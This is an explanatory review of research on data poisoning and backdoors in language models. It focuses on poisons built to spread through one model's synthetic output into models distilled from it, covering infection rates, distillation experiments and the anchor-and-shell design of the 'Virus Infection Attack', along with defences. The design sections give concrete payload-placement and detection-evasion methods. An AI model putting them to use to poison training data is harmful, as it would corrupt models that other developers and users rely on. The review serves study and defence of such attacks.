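# Data poisoning designed to spread through a model's own generated output

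## How one model's output becomes another model's training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A small number of corrupted examples can teach it a false claim or a bias in favour of a product or politician. They can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The payload is the content or behaviour the attacker wants the model to acquire.

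Most research on poisoning examines only the model trained on the corrupted examples. But developers now train language models on a great deal of synthetic data, meaning examples written by a model instead of by people. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation among the stages that use it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on reasoning text that its R1 model had written. If a poisoned model writes such data, the payload may pass to a model that the attacker never poisoned directly, and some attackers could design their poison to spread this way. Like a computer virus, such poison has to get copied as well as do damage.

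### The chain, and who controls which part of it

Suppose developer A trains an assistant on 5,000 question-and-answer pairs, some of them bought from outside contractors, and 100 of the pairs contain a payload. Developer B wants a cheaper model of its own, so it collects prompts, sends each one to A's model, records the answers, discards some, and trains on the rest. A's model is the upstream model, B's is the downstream model, and the step from one to the other through the data is a hop. Liang and colleagues point out that A and B can be the same company, since a developer may well train its next model on its last model's output.

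The attacker can corrupt A's training data or weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but does not control B's prompts, filters or training. B's prompts come from public instruction datasets, real users, or people paid to write them.

Within those limits, the attackers in the literature differ in strength. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) assumes a weak attacker, who bribes a few of the contractors, adds examples to A's dataset once, and does not know the architecture of either model. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025), the attacker builds the entire upstream model and uploads it to a model-sharing site, where B finds it. B still has full control of its own data and training.

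An attacker may be able to guess B's prompts without controlling them. De Muri and colleagues argue that guessing is easy because many developers distil on the same few public datasets. Liang and colleagues drew B's prompts from the same datasets as A's corpus, though from different portions, which gives their attacker some advantage that a real one might lack. Poison planted in an open base model may not reach every model distilled from it, because B may filter its data or ask for kinds of answers in which the payload never comes up. Liang (2026) therefore overstates the case in *VIA*, a short summary of that work, by writing that the poison can reach every such model.

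Another group of attacks spreads between running AI agents through the messages they exchange, without changing the models' weights. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) got ideas to pass from agent to agent through messages and memory files, and found that a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. These attacks are not the subject here.

### Four rates

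Suppose B has collected 5,000 answers from A's model, and a tester has given the same model another 400 prompts, half with the trigger and half without.

| Rate | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | Share of A's training examples that the attacker altered or added | 100 of 5,000, or 2% |
| Infection rate (IR) | Share of the answers B collects that contain the payload | 50 of 5,000, or 1% |
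| Attack success rate (ASR) | How often the model shows the attacker's behaviour when tested for it | 180 of 200 prompts with the trigger, or 90% |
| False trigger rate (FTR) | How often the behaviour appears when no trigger is present | 2 of 200 prompts without it, or 1% |

For a backdoor whose payload is simply the behaviour itself, such as a refusal to answer, the last three rates hang together. Let t be the share of B's prompts that happen to contain the trigger. Then, as long as the model treats B's prompts as it treated the tester's,

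IR ≈ t × ASR + (1 − t) × FTR.

If none of B's prompts contains the trigger, the infection rate equals the false trigger rate, here 1%. If five of the 5,000 prompts contained the trigger by accident, they would add four or five infected answers, since the backdoor works nine times out of ten. If the attacker reduced the false trigger rate to zero, those four or five would be the only infected answers B received, an infection rate below 0.1%. A low false trigger rate hides the backdoor from A's testers, but it also keeps the backdoor out of B's data.

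The formula fails when the payload is a passage describing the behaviour. A model can write out such a passage in an otherwise normal answer without behaving as it describes, so the infection rate can be high while the false trigger rate stays low. The Virus Infection Attack relies on this by placing payloads inside ordinary training answers.

The measured success rate and false trigger rate of a backdoor both depend heavily on how the tester measures them. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) first counted a refusal backdoor as successful only when the answer contained the exact sentence the upstream model had learned, and every downstream model scored 0%. When a second language model judged whether each answer was a refusal in any wording, one downstream model scored 85.5%. The false trigger rate depends on which trigger-free prompts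 the tester picks. In *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), one set of upstream models gave the planted refusal on 0.3% of unaltered prompts but refused 99% of prompts that ended in a wrong string of the same length as the trigger, because the models had learned to react to almost any odd ending.

### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the chain above, the upstream model is the teacher and the downstream model is the student. B can distil in two main ways, and what may pass from teacher to student depends on which one B uses.

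In sequence distillation, a student model trains on text that a teacher model wrote. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced the method to shrink translation systems. At each position in an answer, the student's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −log p(w), where w is the token the teacher wrote there and p(w) is the probability the student gave it. Training the student therefore requires nothing from the teacher except its answers.

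In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes these probabilities.) The loss at each position is −Σ q(k) log p(k), summed over all tokens k in the vocabulary, where q(k) is the teacher's probability for k and p(k) is the student's. B needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which is simple if A has published the weights and often impossible if A sells only text. In practice, B may keep only the most likely tokens at each position; Mansurov and colleagues kept the top 1,000.

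Suppose A's model, asked a harmless question, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening with the attacker's refusal. If B samples 5,000 answers, they will contain an average of 0.5 refusals, and the chance that they contain none is (1 − 0.0001)^5,000, or about 61%. If A's model always writes its most likely token, that chance is 100%. When the answers contain no refusals, a sequence-distilled student has no example of the refusal to learn from. With logit distillation, the training targets for all 5,000 answers include the small probability, unless B has truncated it, along with any rise in it on prompts that resemble the triggered ones. Kim and Rush noted that sampled text approximates the teacher's whole distribution given enough samples, so sequence distillation loses information because B has a finite number of them.

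Mansurov and colleagues trained teacher models to refuse whenever a trigger was present, which they did on at least 98.5% of triggered prompts. They then used both sequence and logit distillation to train students on data that contained no demonstrations of the backdoor. Averaged over four triggers and two kinds of training data, sequence-distilled students refused 1.72% of triggered prompts, no more than the untouched base models did (2.19%). Logit-distilled students refused 20.47% on average, and one of them, with a trigger made of common words, refused 85.5%. Most of the figures rest on a single training run, but the gap between the two methods is large and appears in both model families tested.

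Text does pass on a backdoor when it includes examples of the backdoored behavior. Sumit and colleagues put the trigger in 5% of B's prompts. In one model family, with the trigger at the end of the prompt, students trained only on the teacher's text refused 62% of triggered prompts, compared with 95% for students also trained on the teacher's probabilities. This setup assumes a stronger attacker than the chain above, because someone has to get triggered prompts into B's collection.

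A training process can also pick up patterns that a human reader would miss. Mansurov and colleagues trained upstream models on test questions, had them write sequences of numbers, and trained student models only on those numbers. Some of the students then did better on the test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the evidence is thin. The smallest student scored 29.8% after learning from such a teacher and 28.3% after learning from a clean one, a difference of about three questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the same comparison gave 56.3% and 47.4%, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. Their explanation is that a broad change in a model shifts its choices at many positions, even in unrelated text, while a backdoor changes very little where the trigger is absent.

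On-policy distillation, a newer method, complicates the division because the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies the probabilities the student uses to correct itself. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, found that a backdoored teacher could pass its hidden behaviour to a clean student. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) traces the signal mainly to differences between the teacher's probabilities on triggered and clean inputs. Since the teacher writes no dataset, B has no teacher-written answers in which to count an infection rate.

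### What a poison must do to replicate

To spread from A's model to B's, and then to a third model trained on B's output, a payload must meet three conditions that an ordinary poison need not. It must appear in answers to clean queries, meaning prompts that contain no trigger and are unrelated to the payload. It must remain in the data after B selects what to train on. And B's model must learn it well enough to reproduce it.

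Clean queries matter because B sends almost nothing else. An ordinary backdoor is meant to activate only when someone types the trigger into A's finished model, and to have no effect on other prompts. Some poisons, however, work without a trigger. Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned a model to slant its answers on one type of task, for example by recommending a certain brand in summaries of product reviews. With 25 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of 0.25%, the upstream model gave slanted answers 69.4% of the time on that task, and the downstream model 76.9%. No trigger was necessary because B's prompts included the task, but the attacker did need a sample of B's prompts for it.

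Selection works on whatever the upstream model has written. B may drop answers that are badly written, off the subject, or statistically odd. If B's filter keeps a share a of the infected answers and a share c of the clean ones, the poisoning rate of B's own training set is

a × IR / (a × IR + c × (1 − IR)).

In the example, 50 of the 5,000 answers are infected. A filter that removes 80% of those and 10% of the other 4,950 leaves 10 infected answers among 4,465, so B trains at a poisoning rate of about 0.22% instead of 1%. An ordinary poison only has to get past A's checks once, so B's filters don't affect its success. The calculation assumes that infected answers look different from clean ones. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poison that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. B can hardly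 count the infected answers that carry a payload of that kind, let alone remove them.

How many infected examples the downstream model needs depends on the model and on the text around them. Sumit and colleagues trained students on the same 3,000 prompts, 150 of which ended with the trigger and had the refusal as the answer. In two of the three model families, students learned the backdoor from those 150 examples without a teacher and refused 87% to 93% of triggered prompts. The smallest student, with half a billion parameters, refused only about 10% when people had written the other 2,850 answers, but 62% when the upstream model had written them. A small model may fit its own family's prose more easily, leaving more capacity to learn the few infected examples, though the experiment did not isolate this effect. If so, synthetic data makes the backdoor easier to learn even when infected examples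 are rare.

For the poison to make a second hop, B's model must learn the payload and also write it in answers to clean queries. If it does so at a rate too far below the rate at which it met the payload in training, the infection shrinks with each generation until it disappears. An ordinary attack doesn't require A's model to pass the payload on to another model, and Liang and colleagues found that poison made for such attacks rarely appears in the data B collects.

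## Why ordinary poison rarely reaches the next model

An ordinary poison changes how a model responds to a small set of inputs, such as questions about one politician or prompts that contain a rare word. The planted behavior rarely enters the next model's training data, because the prompts used to generate that data seldom fall in this set and the poisoned model seldom shows it on other prompts.

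### How many prompts touch a poisoned topic

Liang and colleagues estimated how often ordinary prompts would give a poisoned model an opportunity to write its payload. In three public training sets, they counted the prompts related to a payload's subject. For an attack meant to slant a model's opinion of Donald Trump, for example, they looked for prompts that mentioned him. They checked Tulu-3, a general instruction dataset, for two subjects.

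| Training set | Prompts | Share on the poisoned topic | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 (general instructions), one topic | 939,343 | 0.09% | 850 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 160,800 | 0.23% | 370 |
| Tulu-3, another topic | 939,343 | 0.24% | 2,250 |
| OpenO1 (reasoning and mathematics) | 3,201,061 | 0.00% | under 160 |

Counting Tulu-3 once, the three sets hold about 4.3 million prompts. If B drew 5,000 prompts at random from Tulu-3, about five would be on one topic and twelve on the other, far fewer than the 100 poisoned examples in A's training set.

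The poison probably has even fewer chances to appear than these shares suggest, since a prompt can mention Trump without inviting an opinion of him. But the shares also depend on the topic, and all of these topics were narrow. Chaudhari and colleagues targeted a kind of task that B's prompts included, and they passed a bias to a downstream model with only 25 poisoned examples.

### How much poison the upstream models wrote

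Liang and colleagues then poisoned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at a 2% rate, had it answer ordinary prompts, and counted the answers that contained the payload. Three of the payloads needed no trigger: a hostile opinion of a politician, a false value for the mathematical constant e, and praise for one technology company. The researchers added each payload to the training data either as stand-alone text or as the answer to a question.

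As stand-alone text, the opinion had an infection rate of 0.00%, the false constant 1.10% and the praise 0.02%. As answers to questions, the rates were 0.20%, 0.22% and 0.06%. The praise figures are weak evidence about spreading because the upstream models had barely learned it. One never gave the biased recommendation in the tests, and the other gave it in about 5% of them. The false constant is more informative, since the upstream models repeated it in 84% and 100% of tests.

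The team also planted five published backdoors in Alpaca, another general instruction dataset. Each had three versions: one made the model comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak), one made it respond negatively, and one made it refuse.

| Backdoor | What sets it off | IR, jailbreak | IR, negative response | IR, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | One rare word | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.02% |
| MTBA | Any one of several words | 0.05% | 0.30% | 0.25% |
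| CTBA | Several words together | 0.12% | 0.45% | 0.40% |
| Sleeper | A phrase giving the year | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VPI | A topic of conversation | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.00% |

In 13 of these 15 cases, the upstream model showed the planted behaviour in at least 84% of tests with the trigger. On average, though, only 0.12% of the answers to ordinary prompts contained the payload. Liang and colleagues write that infection rates stayed below 0.1%, but 9 of the 21 rates in their results for unmodified attacks are higher. Still, every rate except that of the false constant is less than a quarter of the 2% poisoning rate.

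The jailbreaks have the lowest rates, as one would expect, since general instruction sets contain few harmful requests for a model to comply with. MTBA and CTBA have the highest rates, perhaps because ordinary prompts sometimes contain one of their several trigger words by chance.

Other researchers found similar misfire rates in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026). They planted backdoors that made AI agents send out private data, then ran the models on 5,000 Alpaca prompts. With a one-word trigger, the models misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of the prompts. With triggers of two or more words, they misfired on 0.3% or less, and the backdoors still worked at least 94% of the time.

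### Why the payload stays silent

If 100 of 5,000 training examples are poisoned and the rest are ordinary prompts with ordinary answers, the model reduces its loss most by writing the payload on inputs that resemble the poisoned ones and answering normally everywhere else. Liang and colleagues describe the result as a peak in a narrow part of the input space. The prompts used to generate the next model's training data come from the whole space, so they rarely fall in that part.

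The earlier formula for the infection rate also applies to topics if t is the share of B's prompts on the poisoned topic. The highest share in the count was 0.24%, so a model that always wrote the payload on that topic and never elsewhere would have an infection rate of 0.24%.

The false constant does not fit this account. Liang and colleagues used OpenO1 for that attack, and the share of its prompts on the poisoned topic rounds to zero, so nearly all of the 1.10% must come from answers to prompts on other subjects. Liang and colleagues do not explain the exception. One possible reason is that OpenO1 is full of calculations, where a statement about a mathematical constant fits in easily. The stand-alone format may also have helped, because it ties the statement to no particular question. It cannot be the whole reason, since the hostile opinion in the same format never appeared.

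### Whether more poison would help

Liang and colleagues infer that raising the poisoning rate, even to 40%, would "never" put more poison into the synthetic data, because the attacker cannot control B's prompts. The argument is sound for prompts on the poisoned topic, since more poison does not add such prompts to B's collection, and the model can at most write the payload in response to every one of them. The team also varied the poisoning rate in experiments with unmodified attacks and reports that the infection rate stayed low.

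Ordinary poison rarely spreads because the poisoned model seldom shows the planted behavior on unrelated prompts. How often it does depends on how sharply it has learned to tell poisoned inputs from ordinary ones. In some experiments, more poison sharpened this distinction. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) trained models to answer "Sure" to prompts that contained a trigger. With few poisoned examples, the models also gave that answer without the trigger, at rates that varied widely from run to run. With 50 to 100 poisoned examples, the rate without the trigger fell close to zero, for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Raising the number of poisoned examples to that level would therefore have made the upstream model's ordinary output cleaner.

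Sumit and colleagues found the opposite in one case. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse when a rare string appeared in the prompt, and varied the share of training prompts that contained the string. They measured how often the model refused prompts without it.

| Training prompts with the trigger | Refusals of clean prompts, trigger placed at random | Refusals of clean prompts, trigger always at the end |
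|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 19.7% | 1.5% |

When the trigger appeared at random positions, the model never learned to distinguish it from other odd strings, and more poison only made it refuse more often. If another developer collected this model's answers to clean prompts, about a fifth would contain the refusal, twice the share of poisoned examples in the model's own training set. Ordinary poison can therefore reach the next model's training data. But this example comes from one very small model, and models trained to follow instructions already refuse some requests. An attacker would also gain little, because the developer would notice a model refusing one ordinary request in five.

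Misfires are also a poor way to pass on a backdoor. When the upstream model refuses a prompt without the trigger, B's model gets an example of refusing but no information about the trigger. At most, it learns to refuse more often in general.

### Six backdoors that did not survive distillation

De Muri and colleagues tested whether published backdoors pass to a student when B uses logit distillation. They took six backdoored Llama 2 models released by other researchers. Five carried the jailbreak versions of the backdoors in the table above. The sixth, RLHF-p, came from an attack on training with human feedback, in which the attacker appends a fixed word to prompts. They used each model as the teacher for a clean Llama 2 student, which they trained on Alpaca. They then gave teachers and students 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and used another language model to judge whether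 the responses were harmful.

| Backdoor | Teacher FTR | Teacher ASR | Student FTR | Student ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 2.7% | 23.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| MTBA | 5.0% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA | 5.3% | 36.7% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Sleeper | 4.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| VPI | 3.3% | 19.3% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| RLHF-p | 12.7% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

No student gave harmful responses to more than 6% of triggered requests. For three of the six students, the trigger made no difference or reduced harmful responses. The largest increase was three percentage points, or nine requests out of 300.

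Five of the teachers had weak backdoors. The trigger raised MTBA's rate of harmful responses by only about five points, so its student had little backdoor behavior to learn. Liang and colleagues measured jailbreak success rates of 85% to 90% with the same five designs, though with a different base model and test. RLHF-p is the most important case here, whose teacher complied with 93.3% of triggered requests while its student complied with 2.0%.

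De Muri and colleagues attribute the failed transfer to the rarity of the triggers, whose words appear in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. The teacher also gave harmful responses to 12.7% of requests without the trigger, but its student did so for only 1.3%, probably because Alpaca contains few requests that could prompt such responses.

### When the developer's own prompts contain the trigger

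Ordinary backdoors often pass to B when B's prompts contain the trigger. Sumit and colleagues built their experiments around this condition, which could arise if B gathers prompts from a source an attacker can influence.

The experiments used three model families, distilling Qwen2.5 from 3 billion to half a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 from 3 billion to 1 billion, and Gemma 3 from 4 billion to 1 billion. The trigger was always the same rare two-letter string, and the payload was always the same refusal sentence. Only the trigger's placement varied, either at a random word boundary or at the end of the prompt. Each teacher trained on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. Three runs for each family and placement gave nine teacher-student pairs per placement. The students learned from the teacher's text and probabilities on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which (5%) contained the trigger.

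To find out whether a model had learned this trigger or just a habit of refusing odd-looking prompts, the team also tested six wrong strings of the same length. They defined a model's selectivity as

S = A − C,

where A is the share of prompts with the real trigger that the model refuses and C is the average share it refuses with a wrong string. A model with S near 1 reacts only to the trigger. A model with S near 0 treats the trigger like any other string, whether it refuses both or neither. Each model answered 120 new instructions in eight versions (one with the trigger, six with wrong strings and one unaltered), eight times each.

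The table also includes the students that trained on the same prompts without a teacher.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher refuses: trigger | Teacher refuses: wrong string | Student refuses: trigger | Student refuses: wrong string | Student without teacher refuses: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3% | 51.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen, end | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 43.7% | 10.4% |
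| Llama, random | 99.5% | 38.3% | 47.4% | 28.4% | 15.3% |
| Llama, end | 100.0% | 70.6% | 96.9% | 5.8% | 92.1% |
| Gemma, random | 99.9% | 14.1% | 79.2% | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Gemma, end | 99.7% | 13.1% | 97.4% | 16.9% | 87.7% |

When the trigger was always at the end of the prompt, students in all three families refused at least 95% of triggered prompts. When it was placed randomly, refusal rates ranged from 16.1% for Qwen, no higher than for wrong strings, to 79.2% for Gemma. All nine students trained with random placement were less selective than their teachers. With the trigger at the end, all six Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers, while the Gemma students changed little because their teachers were already selective.

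The final column shows that some students can learn a backdoor without inheriting it from the teacher. When the trigger was at the end, only the small Qwen student needed the teacher. When the trigger moved around, the teacher did help the Llama and Gemma students. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small model can learn a fixed trigger unaided because the signal is consistent, whereas a moving trigger appears in 150 different contexts. They note that their design does not prove this.

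Two further results suggest that what the students learned came from their own data. The Llama students trained with the trigger at the end had almost identical selectivity, about 0.91, although their teachers' ranged from 0.09 to 0.61. The Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end also responded to it in the middle of a prompt, refusing 44%, 84% and 89% of such prompts in the three runs. Their students refused only 10% to 14%, as did students trained without a teacher. A tester who tried the trigger only in the middle of prompts would have wrongly concluded that distillation had removed the backdoor.

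The attack needed a small but not trivial number of triggered prompts. With the trigger at the end, the Qwen student refused only 7% of triggered prompts when 60 of its 3,000 training prompts were triggered, 95% when 150 were, and 98% when 300 were. Because every training set was the same size, the experiments don't show whether the number of poisoned prompts or their share matters more. Sumit and colleagues cite work by Souly and others that found the number matters more. If that applies here, 150 triggered prompts could have the same effect in a far larger collection, where they would be much harder to find. The experiments used one trigger, one refusal and no model above 4 billion parameters, and the team calls the 5% condition (150 prompts) a stress test.

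### What decides whether a backdoor passes

Sumit and colleagues also ran the experiment with no triggered prompts in the students' data. Selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family and for both placements. The teachers still had their backdoors, and the students still learned from the teachers' text and probabilities, but the backdoors did not pass to the students. This agrees with De Muri and colleagues' test and with Mansurov and colleagues' result for sequence distillation. An ordinary backdoor passes to B if B's own prompts contain the trigger, and mostly doesn't otherwise.

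Prompts that contain the trigger may still not be enough to pass on a backdoor. Alpaca has about 52,000 instructions, so if trigger words appear in 1% of them, B would have some 500 such prompts, more than the 150 that sufficed for Sumit and colleagues. Yet De Muri and colleagues' backdoors failed to pass, perhaps partly because a single trigger word is often only a fragment of the full trigger. The payload matters too. A teacher that refuses whenever it meets the trigger will demonstrate the backdoor on any prompt that contains it, but a teacher with a jailbreak backdoor behaves differently only on harmful requests. If B's triggered prompt asks for a recipe, the backdoored teacher and a clean one both supply it, so the student learns nothing about the backdoor.

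This makes the source of the prompts as important to B as the source of the model. Keeping triggered prompts out of the collection stopped the backdoor in every model family Sumit and colleagues tested. Checking only the teacher would have missed the 150 examples that planted the backdoor in Llama and Gemma without a teacher. They recommend training a comparison student on the same prompts without the teacher, which would show where a backdoor came from. However, B usually does not know the trigger, so it cannot search for it. An attacker can also avoid rare triggers by building the trigger from common words, as T-MTB does, or by placing the payload inside ordinary answers, as the Virus Infection Attack does.

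The rule that the trigger has to be in B's prompts has at least one exception. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They had it write number sequences containing no names or French, then trained copies of the original model on them. Copies that learned from the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 sequences answered in French to about 20% of prompts with female names that the teacher had not seen in training. A copy that learned only from the written numbers also acquired the backdoor, but first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. The experiment depended on the student starting from the same base model as the teacher, which Sumit and colleagues' smaller students did not. De Muri and colleagues used Llama 2 for both teacher and student, with the teacher's probabilities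 and a dataset more than half as large as the 90,000 sequences, but their rare-word jailbreaks still did not transfer to the student.

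## How an infectious payload is designed

The Virus Infection Attack (VIA) changes where the payload sits in the training data, tying it to phrases in the model's own answers so that the model can write it on clean queries. An ordinary poison ties the payload to a kind of prompt, and the model may never write it without that kind of prompt. In *TARE* (2026), a study of backdoor defences, a model whose backdoor always worked when triggered produced no payload in 100,000 samples drawn without the trigger.

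### A false constant in unrelated answers

In the false-constant attack, Liang and colleagues used the harmless claim that e equals 3.14 (it is about 2.718). An ordinary attacker would give the false value as the answer to a question about e, but B's prompts are almost never about e.

A VIA attacker takes an ordinary question-and-answer pair and inserts the payload into the answer, leaving the question unchanged. In one published example, the question asks how likely two classmates are to end up in the same mathematics and English groups. The false claim that Euler's number is 3.14 appears partway through the worked solution, which then continues to a final probability.

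If the false statement follows the same short phrase in many such answers, the model learns to continue that phrase with the statement, whatever the question. This phrase, called the anchor, works like a trigger, except that the model writes it unprompted.

The formula for an ordinary backdoor's infection rate depended on t, the share of B's prompts that contain the trigger. For VIA, the corresponding quantity is a, the share of answers in which the upstream model writes the anchor. If the anchor comes up at most once per answer and the payload follows it with probability h, then

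IR ≈ a × h.

Suppose A's model writes the anchor in 40% of its answers and follows it with the payload half the time. Then 1,000 of B's 5,000 answers are infected, even if none of B's prompts mention e. B chooses the prompts but has little control over the stock phrases in the answers.

A backdoor is harder to fit into this scheme because it consists of a prompt and a response. Liang and colleagues turn the pair into a sentence saying that when a user gives the prompt, the model can give the response. B's model is therefore trained on descriptions of the backdoor within unrelated answers, without any demonstrations of it.

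### The objective

Let Q be the query, and split the ordinary answer into three parts:

answer = l + c + r.

Here c is the anchor, l is the text to its left and r is the text to its right. The attacker inserts W, which is the payload P with some linking text, the shell, around it:

poisoned answer = l + c + W + r.

The attacker chooses the anchor and the shell. Write p for probabilities under a clean model and p̃ for probabilities under the poisoned model. Liang and colleagues look for the choice that maximises the average, over ordinary queries, of

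log p̃(answer contains P | Q) + log p̃(l + c + W + r | Q) − log p̃(l + c + r | Q).

The first term rises with the infection rate. The other two together measure how strongly the model prefers the poisoned version of an answer to the clean one. A's training helps the attacker because A's data contains the poisoned version and not the clean one.

The formula above differs slightly from the published one, which takes the logarithm for each answer before averaging. Each answer either contains the payload or doesn't, so a single clean answer would make the average minus infinity. The team presumably meant to take the logarithm of the probability that the payload appears, as the formula above does.

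They then replace this objective with a product, taken over the answers that contain the anchor:

[1 / p(r | Q, l, c)] × p̃(W | Q, l, c) × p̃(r | Q, l, c, W).

The anchor factor, 1 / p(r | Q, l, c), is large when a clean model would assign low probability to the text after the anchor. The reasoning is that a payload is easier to insert where the model has no strong expectation of what comes next. The payload factor, p̃(W | Q, l, c), is the probability that the poisoned model writes the wrapped payload once it reaches the anchor, and a shell that fits the surrounding text should raise it. The continuation factor, p̃(r | Q, l, c, W), is the probability that the model then resumes the original answer. This factor is small when the payload derails the answer, and a derailed answer is also easier for A or B to notice.

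Two of these factors depend on a model trained on the poisoned data, so comparing every pair of anchor and shell would mean training a model for each one. Liang and colleagues instead choose the anchor using the anchor factor alone, then design the shell with the other two in mind. They liken this to a greedy search and acknowledge that it may miss the best pair.

### Scoring an anchor

To estimate the anchor factor without training anything, the team counts phrases in a public dataset. If N(c) is the number of times a phrase appears and M(c) is the number of times its commonest continuation follows it, then

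score(c) = log N(c) − log M(c).

The logarithms are natural. The score equals −log(M/N), so it depends only on the most common continuation's share of all continuations. The counts in this table are invented.

| Times the phrase appears | Times the commonest continuation follows | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 4.6 |
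| 10 | 1 | 10% | 2.3 |

In the first row, placing the payload after 200 of the anchor's 10,000 occurrences makes it the most likely continuation. In the second row, the same 200 insertions leave it far less likely than a continuation that appears almost 9,000 times. This difference matters most when B has the model write its most likely token, or samples with a setting that favours likely tokens. If the model reproduced its training frequencies exactly and B sampled from them without adjustment, the payload would follow the anchor 2% of the time in both cases.

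Liang and colleagues describe a good anchor as both frequent and followed by unpredictable text. The score rewards frequency only indirectly. A phrase that appears N times can score at most log N, so rare phrases cannot score highly, but one phrase can be a hundred times as common as another and still have the same score.

The score also depends on how much text counts as a continuation. If the continuation is the whole rest of the answer, as r is in the notation, almost every continuation is unique, so M(c) is 1 and the score measures only how common the phrase is. Counting only the next few tokens makes the score measure how predictable the text after the phrase is. The team uses a three-token anchor by default and keeps several top-scoring phrases as candidates.

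A defender can compute the same score from A's data. It identifies common phrases that appear in answers on many subjects and normally have varied continuations. Suppose such a phrase appears 1,000 times in A's 5,000 answers, and its most common continuation appears 10 times, for a score of 4.6. If an attacker places one payload after 100 of those occurrences, the payload becomes the most common continuation and the score falls to 2.3. A could spot the drop by comparing the score with the phrase's score in a similar clean dataset, or could read through the most common continuations. The 100 insertions would be much harder to spot this way after a phrase that nearly always has the same continuation.

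An attacker can weaken this signal. Liang and colleagues used three wordings of the false claim about e, and spreading the poison over several anchors leaves fewer copies after each one. A shell can also put different words between the anchor and the payload each time. The defender then has to look for any string that recurs in answers to unrelated questions, however far it is from the anchor. B can run the same search on the answers it collects, where a successful payload will be more frequent than it was in A's data.

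### Shells and similarity matching

A bare claim about e in the middle of a probability problem is conspicuous and may make it hard for the model to resume the answer. The simplest shell is a pair of quotation marks around the payload. The marks are the same every time, which should make them easy for the model to learn, but they don't explain why the claim is there.

Another language model can write the shell instead. It receives the text on both sides of the insertion point and writes a lead-in and a follow-on that connect the payload to that text. In one published example, the original answer is about code for solving quadratic equations. The lead-in moves from the equation to an interesting fact, and the follow-on compares the importance of e with that of complex numbers. The results are uneven. In a short story about lost teenagers, the payload landed mid-sentence and broke the sentence's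 grammar.

Model-written shells made poisoned examples harder to detect in the team's tests, but they sharply lowered the infection rate for two of the three payloads. This may be because the model has to learn many different wrappings instead of a single string.

A shell can also undo the payload. Some of the upstream model's answers state that e is 3.14 and add, in the same sentence, that this is actually the value of π. Others follow a hostile remark about a politician with a reminder to respect different views. These answers count towards the infection rate because they contain the payload's text, but they also train the next model on the correction.

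In his summary of the work, Liang says the poisoned samples can "mutate" during data generation. The term fits the shell, which the model rewrites for each answer, but the design has no step that varies the payload.

In similarity matching, the attacker ranks candidate answers by how close they are in meaning to the payload and poisons the closest ones, so that the payload looks less out of place. For example, a false value for e goes into answers about mathematics, and a remark about a politician goes into answers about politics, leadership or human behaviour. However, the model may then link the payload to the payload's subject, as it does with ordinary poison, and write it less often elsewhere.

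The whole design involves an apparent trade-off between poisoning and infection, which Liang and colleagues note in their conference slides. If the false value of e appears in the training data only as an aside in answers to other questions, the model gets little training in giving it when someone asks for the value of e.

### Does the derivation hold?

In an appendix, Liang and colleagues try to prove that the three-factor product is a lower bound on the objective. They then argue that the anchor score is a lower bound on the product of the anchor factors. If both arguments held, an attacker who raised the score would raise a guaranteed minimum for the objective.

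Some of the steps are sound. An answer that contains the anchor followed by the wrapped payload also contains the payload, so the payload is at least as likely as the longer string. The comparison between poisoned and clean answers is also correct. Both versions begin with l + c, so that part cancels:

p̃(l + c + W + r | Q) / p̃(l + c + r | Q) = p̃(W | Q, l, c) × p̃(r | Q, l, c, W) / p̃(r | Q, l, c).

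The inequality just before Equation 9 is reversed. As written, an answer would be at least as likely to contain the anchor followed by the payload as to contain the anchor at all. In the earlier example, the anchor appears in 40% of answers and both appear in that order in 20%, so the inequality would require 20% to be at least 40%. The error is harmless because Equation 9 only repeats Equation 8, which does not depend on the inequality.

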